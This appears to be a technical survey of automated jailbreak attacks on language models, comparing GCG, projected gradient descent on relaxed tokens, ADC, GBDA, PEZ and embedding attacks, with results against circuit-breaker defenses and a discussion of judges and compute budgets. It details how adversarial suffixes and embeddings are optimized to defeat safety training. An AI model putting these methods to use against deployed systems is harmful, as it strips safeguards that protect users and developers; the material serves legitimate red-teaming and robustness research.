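# Continuous relaxations and random search as alternatives to GCG for attacking language models

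## GCG and the difficulty of searching over tokens

A large language model writes text one token at a time. Each token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful material, and a jailbreak is an input that gets such a request answered anyway. The first jailbreaks were mostly made by hand, by people who wrote misleading scenarios and tried them out. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated this with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that it adjusts until the model complies. The suffix is 20 tokens long by default and mostly gibberish to a human reader.

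GCG became the usual baseline for automated attacks, but it is slow. Three papers from 2024 each replace a part of it. One runs projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens, another optimizes token embeddings, and the third swaps tokens at random, using the output probabilities as feedback.

### The target loss

A search needs a score that improves gradually, and "complied or refused" is too coarse to steer by. Zou and colleagues instead choose the opening of the response they would like, a phrase that agrees to help and restates the request, and measure how likely the model is to begin that way. If x is the prompt with its suffix and y₁, …, y_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, the target loss is

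L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The loss is 0 for an opening the model is certain to produce and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%, so the attacker wants a lower loss. The attacker can compute every term of the sum in a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text), because the attacker supplies the opening instead of waiting for the model to write it.

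GCG targets an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, on the assumption that a model that starts this way will continue. Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but that prescribes one wording when many would do. Targeting only the first word is too permissive, since a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would also score well. Even an opening that restates the request doesn't guarantee compliance. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which GCG obtains the target opening but the model then says it cannot help.

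Minimizing this loss is hard because the space of possible suffixes is large and discrete. Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two open models in most of these experiments, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens can take 32,000²⁰ values, or about 10⁹⁰. Images have even more possible values, yet Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, made four vision-language systems produce toxic text in every trial by adjusting the pixels of an input image for at most 500 steps. An attacker can use the gradient to decide whether to make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, but a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token.

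### One step of GCG

GCG still uses a gradient, which it gets by treating the choice of token as continuous. The model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of real numbers that represent tokens inside it. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The loss is therefore a smooth function of the vector's entries, and GCG can differentiate it with respect to them even though an entry of 0.3 corresponds to no text. With the default settings, one step runs as follows.

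1. A forward pass and a backward pass compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions. This gives 32,000 numbers per position, one for every token that could go there.
2. At each position GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient, which makes 5,120 possible swaps in all.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random. Each changes a single token.
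4. A forward pass for each of the 512 altered suffixes measures its true target loss.
5. The altered suffix with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, even if none of the 512 improves on the old one.

GCG chooses its shortlist using a linear estimate of how each token swap would change the loss. Xu and colleagues derive that replacing a token with embedding e by a token v with embedding e_v changes the loss by roughly ∇L · (e_v − e), where ∇L is the gradient at e. Since e is the same for every candidate at a given position, ranking tokens by their one-hot gradient, ∇L · e_v, ranks them by estimated loss.

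The default run of 500 steps takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes to test candidates, plus 500 gradient computations, for one request on one model. Without the shortlist it would take far more, because each step has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, of which GCG tests one in 1,250. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that discrete attacks typically take more than 100,000 model calls. They ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna at 0.3 steps per second on one A100 graphics processor, with only 256 candidates per step. At that pace, 500 steps take 28 minutes. That is practical for an attacker with a single request, but too slow for a researcher who wants to compare many models or train a model against fresh attacks at every update.

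Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 99% of 100 requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. They compared it with AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in advance and runs all its tests there. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt reached 95% and 45%. The difference was larger when the model had to output an exact string. GCG then succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. How well GCG works depends heavily on the model. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, reran the standard attack on five open models and found success rates from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on a Mistral model.

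### The relaxation gap

A toy example shows why GCG must test its candidates. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − 0.5)², where x is the embedding given to the model. The current token is A. The slope of the loss at x = 0 is 2(0 − 0.5) = −1, so the linear estimate is that swapping A for B will lower the loss by 1. But the swap leaves the loss unchanged at 0.25, because the curve turns upward halfway between the two tokens.

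The same problem occurs in real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. A linear estimate is most accurate near the point where it is taken, as *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out, but a token swap is a large move. GCG's ranking makes this worse by favoring larger moves. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a distant token can outrank a nearer one that is better aligned with the downhill direction. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses prompt optimization to find text that activates chosen features of a model, measured how well the ranking works. The swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranking, so a high rank was a poor predictor of whether a swap would help, although a few top-ranked swaps helped a great deal. The gradient in GCG is best thought of as a loose filter, since GCG selects swaps mainly by testing them with forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks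 with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and keeps the tests unchanged, reasoning that a method that chooses by true loss can tolerate an inexact gradient.

The toy example also suggests a way to avoid the tests. If the attacker may feed in a blend of half A and half B, then x = 0.5 and the loss is 0, and gradient descent finds that point easily. Replacing a choice among tokens with a continuous quantity in this way is called a relaxation. The permitted blends form a simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1, and its corners are the one-hot vectors. But the attacker usually needs text in the end, and rounding the blend to A or B brings the loss back to 0.25. The drop in attack strength from the relaxed solution to real tokens is called the relaxation gap. A better rounding rule would not help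 here, since both corners have the same loss.

Zou and colleagues note that attacking a model through freely chosen embeddings is relatively trivial, but that the resulting vectors typically don't correspond to any tokens.

### Two earlier relaxations

Two relaxations were available before GCG, and neither did well against safety-trained chat models. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced the older one, GBDA, to fool text classifiers. GBDA optimizes a probability distribution over texts. For each position, it keeps one adjustable score per vocabulary token, adds random noise to the scores and turns the result into weights that sum to 1. This is the Gumbel-Softmax method, and a temperature setting controls how close the weights come to a one-hot vector. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings,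 and gradient descent adjusts the scores. After optimization, the attacker samples texts from the distribution.

The attack worked against classifiers, cutting the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a news-sorting task. But Guo and colleagues warned that a sampled text may fail even after the relaxed loss has reached its minimum, so they drew samples until one succeeded. Geisler and colleagues point out that a low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot, but nothing in the method makes the underlying distribution concentrate on one token per position. Many texts therefore stay probable, while a jailbreak may need one particular combination of tokens.

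*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which runs the model only on real tokens, not blends. PEZ keeps a continuous embedding for each position and rounds it to the nearest real token before every run. It then takes the gradient at the rounded point and applies it to the continuous embedding. In the toy example, the continuous embedding starts at 0 and moves right. Once it passes 0.5, it rounds to B, where the slope is +1, and it moves back. This can continue indefinitely, with the loss staying at 0.25. PEZ found good text prompts for image generators, where the score is the similarity between text and picture. It fails against chat models, probably because it uses the same unreliable gradient as GCG without the 512 tests that correct for it.

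Zou and colleagues measured 4% success for GBDA and 11% for PEZ on Vicuna, and 0% for both on Llama 2. The comparison was uneven because all methods ran for 500 steps, but GBDA and PEZ worked on only 16 suffixes at a time, for a total of 8,000 evaluations against GCG's 256,000. Tuning also matters. Geisler and colleagues chose GBDA's settings through a large random search, and the tuned attack reached 40% success on Vicuna within a minute, by a lenient measure.

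Carlini and colleagues provide better evidence that the search was the problem. GBDA had succeeded in at most 1% of their attempts to make Vicuna produce toxic words, which could have meant either that Vicuna was robust or that GBDA was weak. So they built test cases on GPT-2, a small model with no safety training, in which brute force had already found an input that produced the required output. GBDA solved 3.1% of them, and 9.5% when allowed ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that a stronger search over text would break safety-trained models, and GCG did so a month later.

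### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the model they can access. Someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has the widest access, to both embeddings and weights. They can skip the vocabulary and feed in any vectors, which removes the relaxation gap because the vectors don't have to be rounded to tokens. But the attack works only where the attacker controls the model's input layer. A text interface does not accept vectors, and Wen and colleagues note that vectors made for one model do not fit another with different embeddings.

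GCG, GBDA and PEZ work with tokens and gradients. They need the weights during the search, but their output is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's output partly explained the high figures. Transfer is patchy. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes made on four other open models never worked on Llama 2.

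In the most limited form of access considered here, the attacker sends text and receives the response along with the logprobs (logarithms of the probabilities) of some candidate tokens. From these, the attacker can tell whether swapping a token made a compliant opening more likely, but not which swap to try next.

### Judging success

All of these percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of test requests for which some judge counts the attack as successful. Early studies searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if they found none. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also found that changing how much text the model may write could alone shift keyword-based rates by up to 30%. Later studies use a language model as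 the judge, or a classifier trained for the purpose.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG for 250 steps on 50 requests and scored the results in three ways.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 18% | 34% | 28% |

No fixed conversion exists between the rows, since the classifier and the language model give nearly the same result on Vicuna but differ by a factor of more than four on Llama 2. Across this study and the earlier ones, GCG's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model ranges from 4% to 88%, but the judge is not the only difference. Zou and colleagues got the 88% by optimizing a single suffix on 25 requests together and scoring it on those same requests. The number of steps and the sampling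 settings also differ.

Some judges agree with people more often than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on responses that people had labeled, including responses to GCG. On one dataset, the best judge agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time but counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. When an attacker needs only one try to pass, each extra try raises the chance that a failed attack is counted as a success.

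Repeated attempts raise the success rate even with a perfect judge. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 1% of the time per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates: the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, with attempts counted alike, and the judge must measure the behavior in question. Running two attacks in the same study only partly meets these conditions, because the ranking can still depend on the judge. On Vicuna, the trained classifier gave success rates of 36% for GCG and 4% for AutoDAN, an attack based on a genetic algorithm, while the language model gave 34% for GCG and 64% for AutoDAN.

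## Projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens

GCG spends nearly all its computation testing token swaps because its gradient does not reliably identify good ones. Geisler and colleagues avoid these tests with projected gradient descent (PGD), which lets each position in the suffix hold a blend of tokens and adjusts all the blends at once by gradient descent. PGD has been a standard attack on image classifiers for years. On text, it must also handle the relaxation gap, which is why much of the method is designed to keep the blends close to single tokens.

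### One step of PGD

PGD stores a weight for every vocabulary token at every position in the suffix. The weights at each position are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a point on the simplex, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. PGD adjusts these weights directly, while GBDA adjusts scores that a softmax function converts into positive weights summing to 1.

1. A forward and a backward pass compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to every weight.
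2. PGD subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the weights.
3. The simplex projection moves the result to the nearest valid set of weights.
4. The entropy projection pushes the weights at each position towards a single token if they are still too evenly spread.
5. PGD rounds each position to the token with the largest weight (the argmax).
6. A second forward pass measures the target loss of the rounded text, and PGD saves the text if this is the lowest loss so far.

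The search then continues from the blends, not from the rounded text. At the end PGD returns the best text it saved.

Suppose one position has a vocabulary of three tokens, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the gradient is (−4, −2, 3) and the step size is 0.1, the gradient step gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). These are not valid weights, since they sum to 1.3 and one is negative. The simplex projection subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero, using the number that makes the remaining entries sum to 1. Here the number is 0.2, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

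The third token now has a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot produce. The simplex projection therefore reduces the number of candidate tokens without any further rule. In one run on a Falcon model, Geisler and colleagues found that the two projections cut the candidates per position from about 65,000 to about 10.

### The entropy projection

To measure how evenly the weights are spread, PGD uses the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the weight of token i. The index is 0 when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight. For weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0), it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Suppose the attacker sets a target of 0.32.

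All points with the same Gini index lie at the same distance from the center, which gives equal weight to each token whose weight is still nonzero. PGD can therefore reach the target by moving the point straight away from the center. In the example, the center is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the point is 0.28 away from it. The target requires a distance of √(1 − 0.32 − 1/2) = 0.42, which is 1.5 times as far. Moving the point to that distance gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), whose Gini index is 0.32. When more tokens have nonzero weight, this move can make a weight negative. PGD then repeats the simplex projection and may miss the target on that step, but it reaches the target over several steps.

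The published pseudocode for this projection contains an inequality that is most likely printed backwards. As written, it leaves a point unchanged if the point lies within the required distance of the center and rescales it otherwise. The point (0.7, 0.3, 0) would therefore stay put, while (0.9, 0.1, 0), which is closer to a single token, would move back to (0.8, 0.2, 0). This would stop the weights from settling on one token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) has the same inequality in its appendix, although its text describes a projection that keeps the weights close to one-hot. The appendix does fix a misplaced bracket in the simplex projection. Reversing the inequality gives the behavior that both papers describe.

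### Restarts and variable length

In the worked example, rounding gives the first token both before and after the step. This can happen at every position, so a PGD step may leave the text unchanged, whereas a GCG step always swaps a token. Geisler and colleagues note that PGD sometimes runs for many steps before it finds a better text. After too long without improvement, it restarts from the best text so far. The entropy projection starts weak and gets stronger, then its strength cycles together with the step size.

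PGD can also change the length of the suffix. It gives each position i an extra number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and adds log mᵢ + log mⱼ to the score that determines how much position i attends to position j. The softmax turns this sum into a factor of mᵢmⱼ on the weight of token j, and mᵢ cancels when the weights are normalized. At mⱼ = 1 the token counts fully, and at mⱼ = 0 its score is minus infinity, so the rest of the text cannot attend to it. Because mⱼ can also take values in between, gradient descent can add or remove a token gradually.

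### Results against GCG

Geisler and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 requests. These are their results on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

| Attack | Success within 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD and GCG differ by only four successful requests, and the judge only searched for refusal phrases. GCG had also taken only about 18 steps by the end of the minute, which suggests that Vicuna is too easy to attack for success rates to distinguish the two methods. PGD's lead is clearer in the target loss, where it matched GCG's results up to ten times faster. PGD also had the benefit of tuning, since the researchers tried 128 settings for it on Vicuna, using 50 of the 100 test requests, and describe no such search for GCG.

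PGD's times are amortized over 25 requests. The researchers attacked all 25 in parallel and divided the total time by 25, so a minute per request means a 25-minute run that returns 25 results. For a researcher with hundreds of requests, only the total matters. An attacker with a single request would gain less, because one prompt does not keep a graphics processor busy, whereas GCG fills the processor with hundreds of variants of the same prompt.

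The entropy projection and variable length seem to contribute little to PGD. Without either, the average target loss on Vicuna was 0.092. Variable length lowered it to 0.085, and adding the entropy projection lowered it to 0.078. The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.014, so the ranges overlap. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the gain over GBDA to PGD's relaxation, which adjusts the token weights directly.

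The 2025 paper provides a harder test, with 200 requests from HarmBench and a trained classifier as the judge. It also tries a REINFORCE objective in place of one that rewards a single fixed opening. The attack samples responses from the model, has a judge score how harmful they are, and changes the prompt to make the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. The relaxation stays the same, and GCG can use the same objective.

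| Model | GCG, fixed opening | PGD, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% | 73% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% | 95% | 94% |

With the fixed opening, PGD does far better than GCG on Llama 3 and far worse on Llama 2, so neither attack is stronger in general. The comparison isn't exact, because PGD could edit 50 tokens around the request and GCG only 20 after it. Changing the goal raised the success rate in every row, usually by more than switching attacks did. However, Geisler and colleagues found that it increased the average computation per step, which was 9.4 times higher for GCG and 33.3 times higher for PGD. The increase was larger for PGD because its steps take so little computation to begin with.

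### Tightening the blends as errors fall

PGD tightens its blends on a schedule. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the tightening to progress on the target instead. After each gradient step their attack, ADC, counts how many target tokens the model still predicts wrongly. It then keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where

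S = exp(number of wrong target tokens),

and rescales them to sum to 1. With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which hardly restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. With three it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token. ADC handles fractions by mixing. One wrong token gives S ≈ 2.7, so in a suffix of 20 tokens, 14 positions keep three options and six keep two. The search can thus move freely while the target is far away, and by the time the model predicts the whole target there is no blend left to round.

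The rule matters a great deal on Llama 2, where Hu and colleagues got 96.2% success with it, compared with 29.0%, 62.3% and 0% when they fixed S at 1, 2 and 3. This is much stronger evidence for controlling the blends than PGD's ablation on Vicuna, where the loss was already close to zero without the entropy projection. Removing momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, cut success on Llama 2 to 4.0%.

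ADC runs 16 searches from different random starts and needs 93% as much compute as a default GCG run. A variant, ADC+, runs eight searches and, if they all fail, uses 100 GCG steps to improve the best result. It needs 67% as much compute as GCG. On 200 HarmBench requests, ADC+ succeeded on 92% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 34.5% for GCG. The rates were 56.5% and 28.0% on the 13-billion-parameter version, and 99.0% and 79.5% on the smaller Qwen model. On four other models, GCG's success rates were 83.5% to 90.5% and ADC+'s were 96.7% to 100%. On a Zephyr model trained against GCG-style attacks, ADC+ reached 26.5% and GCG 0%, but an attack that uses a language model to write its prompts reached 76.5%.

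Hu and colleagues took the GCG figures from the HarmBench paper rather than rerunning the attack. ADC+ ends with a GCG stage, so its results can't be credited to the relaxation alone. When Llama 2 had to output an exact string, ADC succeeded 32.6% of the time, GCG 41.3% and ADC+ 75.4%. ADC slows down once the loss is low, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its large fixed step size, and GCG's single-token swaps are good at reducing the loss from there.

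### Other ways to move on the simplex

Hu and colleagues also offer a reason for GBDA's weakness. Under a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight, so a weight that has fallen close to zero hardly changes after that. In PGD and ADC, a token's weight can rise from zero on the next step.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) complicates this explanation. The paper describes Soft-GCG, which uses the same noisy softmax as GBDA but lowers the temperature during the run until the blends are nearly single tokens. On Llama 2, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher success rate. The evidence is thin because the researchers made only one suffix per configuration and judged success by searching for refusal phrases. The attack never worked on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

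Exponentiated gradient descent avoids the projection onto the simplex. It multiplies each weight by exp(−ηg), where g is the weight's gradient and η is the step size, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) found that it beat GCG and their own reimplementation of PGD on all five models tested. On Llama 2, it scored 20.5%, compared with 13.5% for GCG and 8.5% for PGD. However, they gave the methods equal numbers of steps, not equal computing power.

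### A benchmark with equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) compares more than 30 attacks, giving each a budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each attack must find a 15-token input that makes the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the budget covers roughly 300,000 forward passes, slightly more than a default GCG run. The table gives the average target loss for three of the five models and for all five together. "Tuned" means the researchers tried 100 settings of the attack on Qwen.

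| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 2B | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 7.62 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 3.54 | 7.12 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 8.62 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 5.32 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | 10.89 | 5.24 | 1.27 | 6.03 |
| I-GCG (a refinement of GCG), tuned | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Agent-designed variant of ADC | 4.49 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

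GCG, PGD and ADC have nearly the same average loss, but ADC's varies most between models. GBDA averaged 11.01 and PEZ 11.21. The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, guessing uniformly from Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4, which is lower than GBDA's 12.15 on that model. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to a probability of about 1% per token, so even the better attacks usually failed to produce the target sequence.

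Tuning lowered GCG's average by more than one point, far more than the difference between GCG and either relaxation. Tuning made ADC worse overall because the settings that helped on Qwen were bad for Llama-2.

The best results came from an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that wrote and tested new attack algorithms in a loop, starting from the published ones. It combined ADC with a method that rescales gradients at the model's normalization layers. It also summed the losses of the parallel searches, so that running more of them no longer changed the effective step size. A second agent, based on Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same idea independently. Rescaling the gradients did little for PGD, which still had a loss of 8.66 on Qwen, while the ADC version fell below 1.41 on its first try. The improvements did not carry over to every model. On Llama-2, the two best variants had losses of 4.17 and 4.49,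 well above the 3.05 of tuned GCG.

Random targets are useful for comparing optimizers because an attack cannot succeed by making the target a natural thing to write next, so a low loss must come from the search. The benchmark does not test whether a method can elicit the easier target used in jailbreaks, an ordinary sentence that agrees to help, or achieve the harder goal of a response that goes on to comply. It also removes parts designed for jailbreaks, including the extra weight that PGD's default settings give to the first target token. Random search relies on such parts and ranks near the bottom. *Claudini* therefore warns that a method that scores poorly on this benchmark may still be a good attack.

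The agent-designed attacks transferred to one practical task. They made a 70-billion-parameter model output a chosen word in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method, even though the model had been trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input data. This task also rewards exact output, so it is closer to the benchmark than to a jailbreak.

### Time, queries and FLOPs

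*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running attacks under common conditions, records queries (forward passes), elapsed time and FLOPs separately, since each can rank attacks differently. Counting forward passes favors PGD because it leaves out the backward pass, a large part of a PGD step but a tiny part of a GCG step. It also ignores text length, although a forward pass takes more computation on longer text. Elapsed time captures both effects but depends on the hardware and on how many prompts run in parallel, as PGD's amortized times show.

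An attack's FLOP count doesn't depend on the hardware, but it does depend on how researchers count the backward pass. Hu and colleagues count it as one forward pass, since the attack needs gradients only for the input. *Claudini* counts it as two, the usual figure for training. An ADC step therefore counts as three forward passes under Hu and colleagues' method and four under *Claudini*'s. For the same FLOP budget, ADC gets a quarter fewer steps under *Claudini*'s method, while the number of GCG steps hardly changes.

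The toolbox also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample responses to it. GCG uses a lot of compute on the search and may need only one response, while an attack that makes small random edits to a prompt uses almost none on each edit but needs many responses. A single total would hide this difference, which matters to an attacker who can search on their own hardware but must pay for every response from the target.

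Software errors can outweigh all of these choices. Some token sequences cannot come from any text, because the tokenizer would merge neighboring tokens when encoding the text. An attack that produces such a sequence works in the experiment but fails in a chat window. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for such merges. This check and other tokenization fixes raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on the same model and requests.

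## Embedding attacks on open-weight models

PGD pushes its blends toward real tokens. The embedding attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) drops this constraint. It optimizes the vectors that enter the model and never converts them to tokens, so it has no relaxation gap. But a text interface can't accept such vectors, so the attack works only on a model that the attacker runs.

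### How the attack works

The attacker freezes the model's weights, leaves the request unchanged and adds extra embedding vectors after it. If x stands for the embeddings of the request, e for the extra vectors and y for the target opening, each iteration computes

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L(x ‖ e, y)),

where L is the target loss, ‖ joins the two sequences and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every number in e moves up or down by the same amount. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, normalized gradients and momentum, and found signed steps the most stable.

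The attack has more freedom than PGD, even before PGD rounds its result to real tokens. PGD can feed in only weighted averages of real token embeddings, while this attack's vectors can take any value, and Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far they move. Attacks on images usually have such a limit so that people don't notice the change, but this attack doesn't need to go unnoticed. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 uses 4,096 numbers per token, so 20 extra vectors give the attack 81,920 numbers to adjust.

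An individual attack fits the perturbation e to one request. A universal attack minimizes the average loss over many requests, (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ ‖ e, yᵢ), so that the attacker can reuse the same e on new requests.

### Results on safety-trained models

Individual attacks succeeded on every HarmBench request against every model that Schwinn and colleagues tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models gave an affirmative response after nine iterations on average. The reported computing time was 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request, compared with 22 to 23 minutes for GCG. The shorter times probably don't cover whole runs, because the attack ran for 2,000 iterations on the two models that had a defense called circuit breakers. That would leave less than a millisecond per iteration.

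The 100% is a cumulative attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's output 20 times during each run and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 responses passed the judge. This rule raises the success rate and makes the comparison with GCG uneven, because GCG normally produces only one response, at the end of its run.

Schwinn and colleagues also describe generating 100 tokens after the request, the perturbation and the target opening, which suggests that the evaluation supplied the start of the model's answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested supplying an opening without any optimization. This succeeded on 95.0% of requests with Mistral and 84.9% with Llama 3, but on only 4.9% and 3.3% after they added their defense. The perturbation may therefore have contributed little to the final success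 rate on ordinary models, but it must account for most of the success on the defended ones.

Responses under attack were fluent as measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. A separate classifier rated them significantly more toxic than normal responses on Llama 2 and Mistral, but not on Vicuna. Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether the content was correct or whether the attack made the model invent more. In one printed sample, the model responds to a request about a violent crime with instructions for fraud.

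The universal attack used a single perturbation, optimized on half of the requests and tested on the other half. With Llama 2, it succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests after 20 iterations. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training reached 88.8% after 50 iterations, a rate the universal attack matched after nine. However, the perturbation was optimized on requests from the same benchmark as the test requests, while the fine-tuning used 100 conversations from another dataset.

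Rounding the finished vectors to the nearest tokens did not produce a working text attack. Schwinn and colleagues instead asked Llama 2 to write text jailbreaks while it was under the embedding attack, a request it generally declined without the perturbation. These jailbreaks succeeded on 43.6% of unseen requests, with 200 attempts per request.

### The circuit-breaker dispute

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, and an attack succeeds once it gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model even after it has begun to comply. The training penalizes

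max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where h is the model's internal representation of a harmful text and h₀ is the original model's representation of the same text. The penalty is zero when the two are at right angles. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. If the training works, a model that starts a harmful response soon loses the thread and produces nonsense.

Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that embedding attacks rarely succeeded against their two defended models. Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test with the same code and judge but changed the attack (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

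| Embedding attack | Defended Mistral 7B | Defended Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The original attack used plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, so Schwinn and Geisler switched to signed gradient steps. They also started from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated letter. When the attack started from the repeated letter, the models generated the target opening correctly but then kept repeating the letter. Minimizing the loss didn't prevent this failure because the loss covers only the opening.

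Accepting any of 20 responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a judge that passed 5.8% of failed attacks, like the best one in Mu's test, would pass at least one of 20 failed responses about 70% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 successes by hand and found one error, but other responses to the same request had succeeded. They also found three successes among 20 responses that the judge had marked as failures. The 100% success rate is therefore unlikely to be due to the judge's errors.

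Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong in their circuit-breaker paper. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is too strong to be a realistic test of proprietary models. They consider it relevant mostly to open-weight models, though they also recommend it as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

The new results do not contradict the defense's earlier results against text attacks. In the original tests, circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3. However, Schwinn and Geisler mention evaluations by others, still under way at the time, in which handwritten jailbreaks got past the defense.

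### The cost of extra responses

Generating extra responses adds little to the compute an attack needs. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate that the single response at the end of a default GCG run takes less than 0.01% of the total compute. They count 2N FLOPs per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters. If the request, perturbation and target total 60 tokens, a forward pass over them takes 120N FLOPs and a backward pass takes 240N.

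- A 100-token response costs 2N × 160 = 320N.
- A step of the embedding attack costs 6N × 60 = 360N.
- The 512 forward passes in a GCG step cost 512 × 2N × 60, or about 61,000N.

One GCG step therefore uses as much compute as generating about 190 responses. In an embedding attack, generating a response takes about as much compute as a step, so generating 20 responses during a 200-step run adds 9% to the compute. Elapsed time increases by more than 9% because the model generates tokens one at a time.

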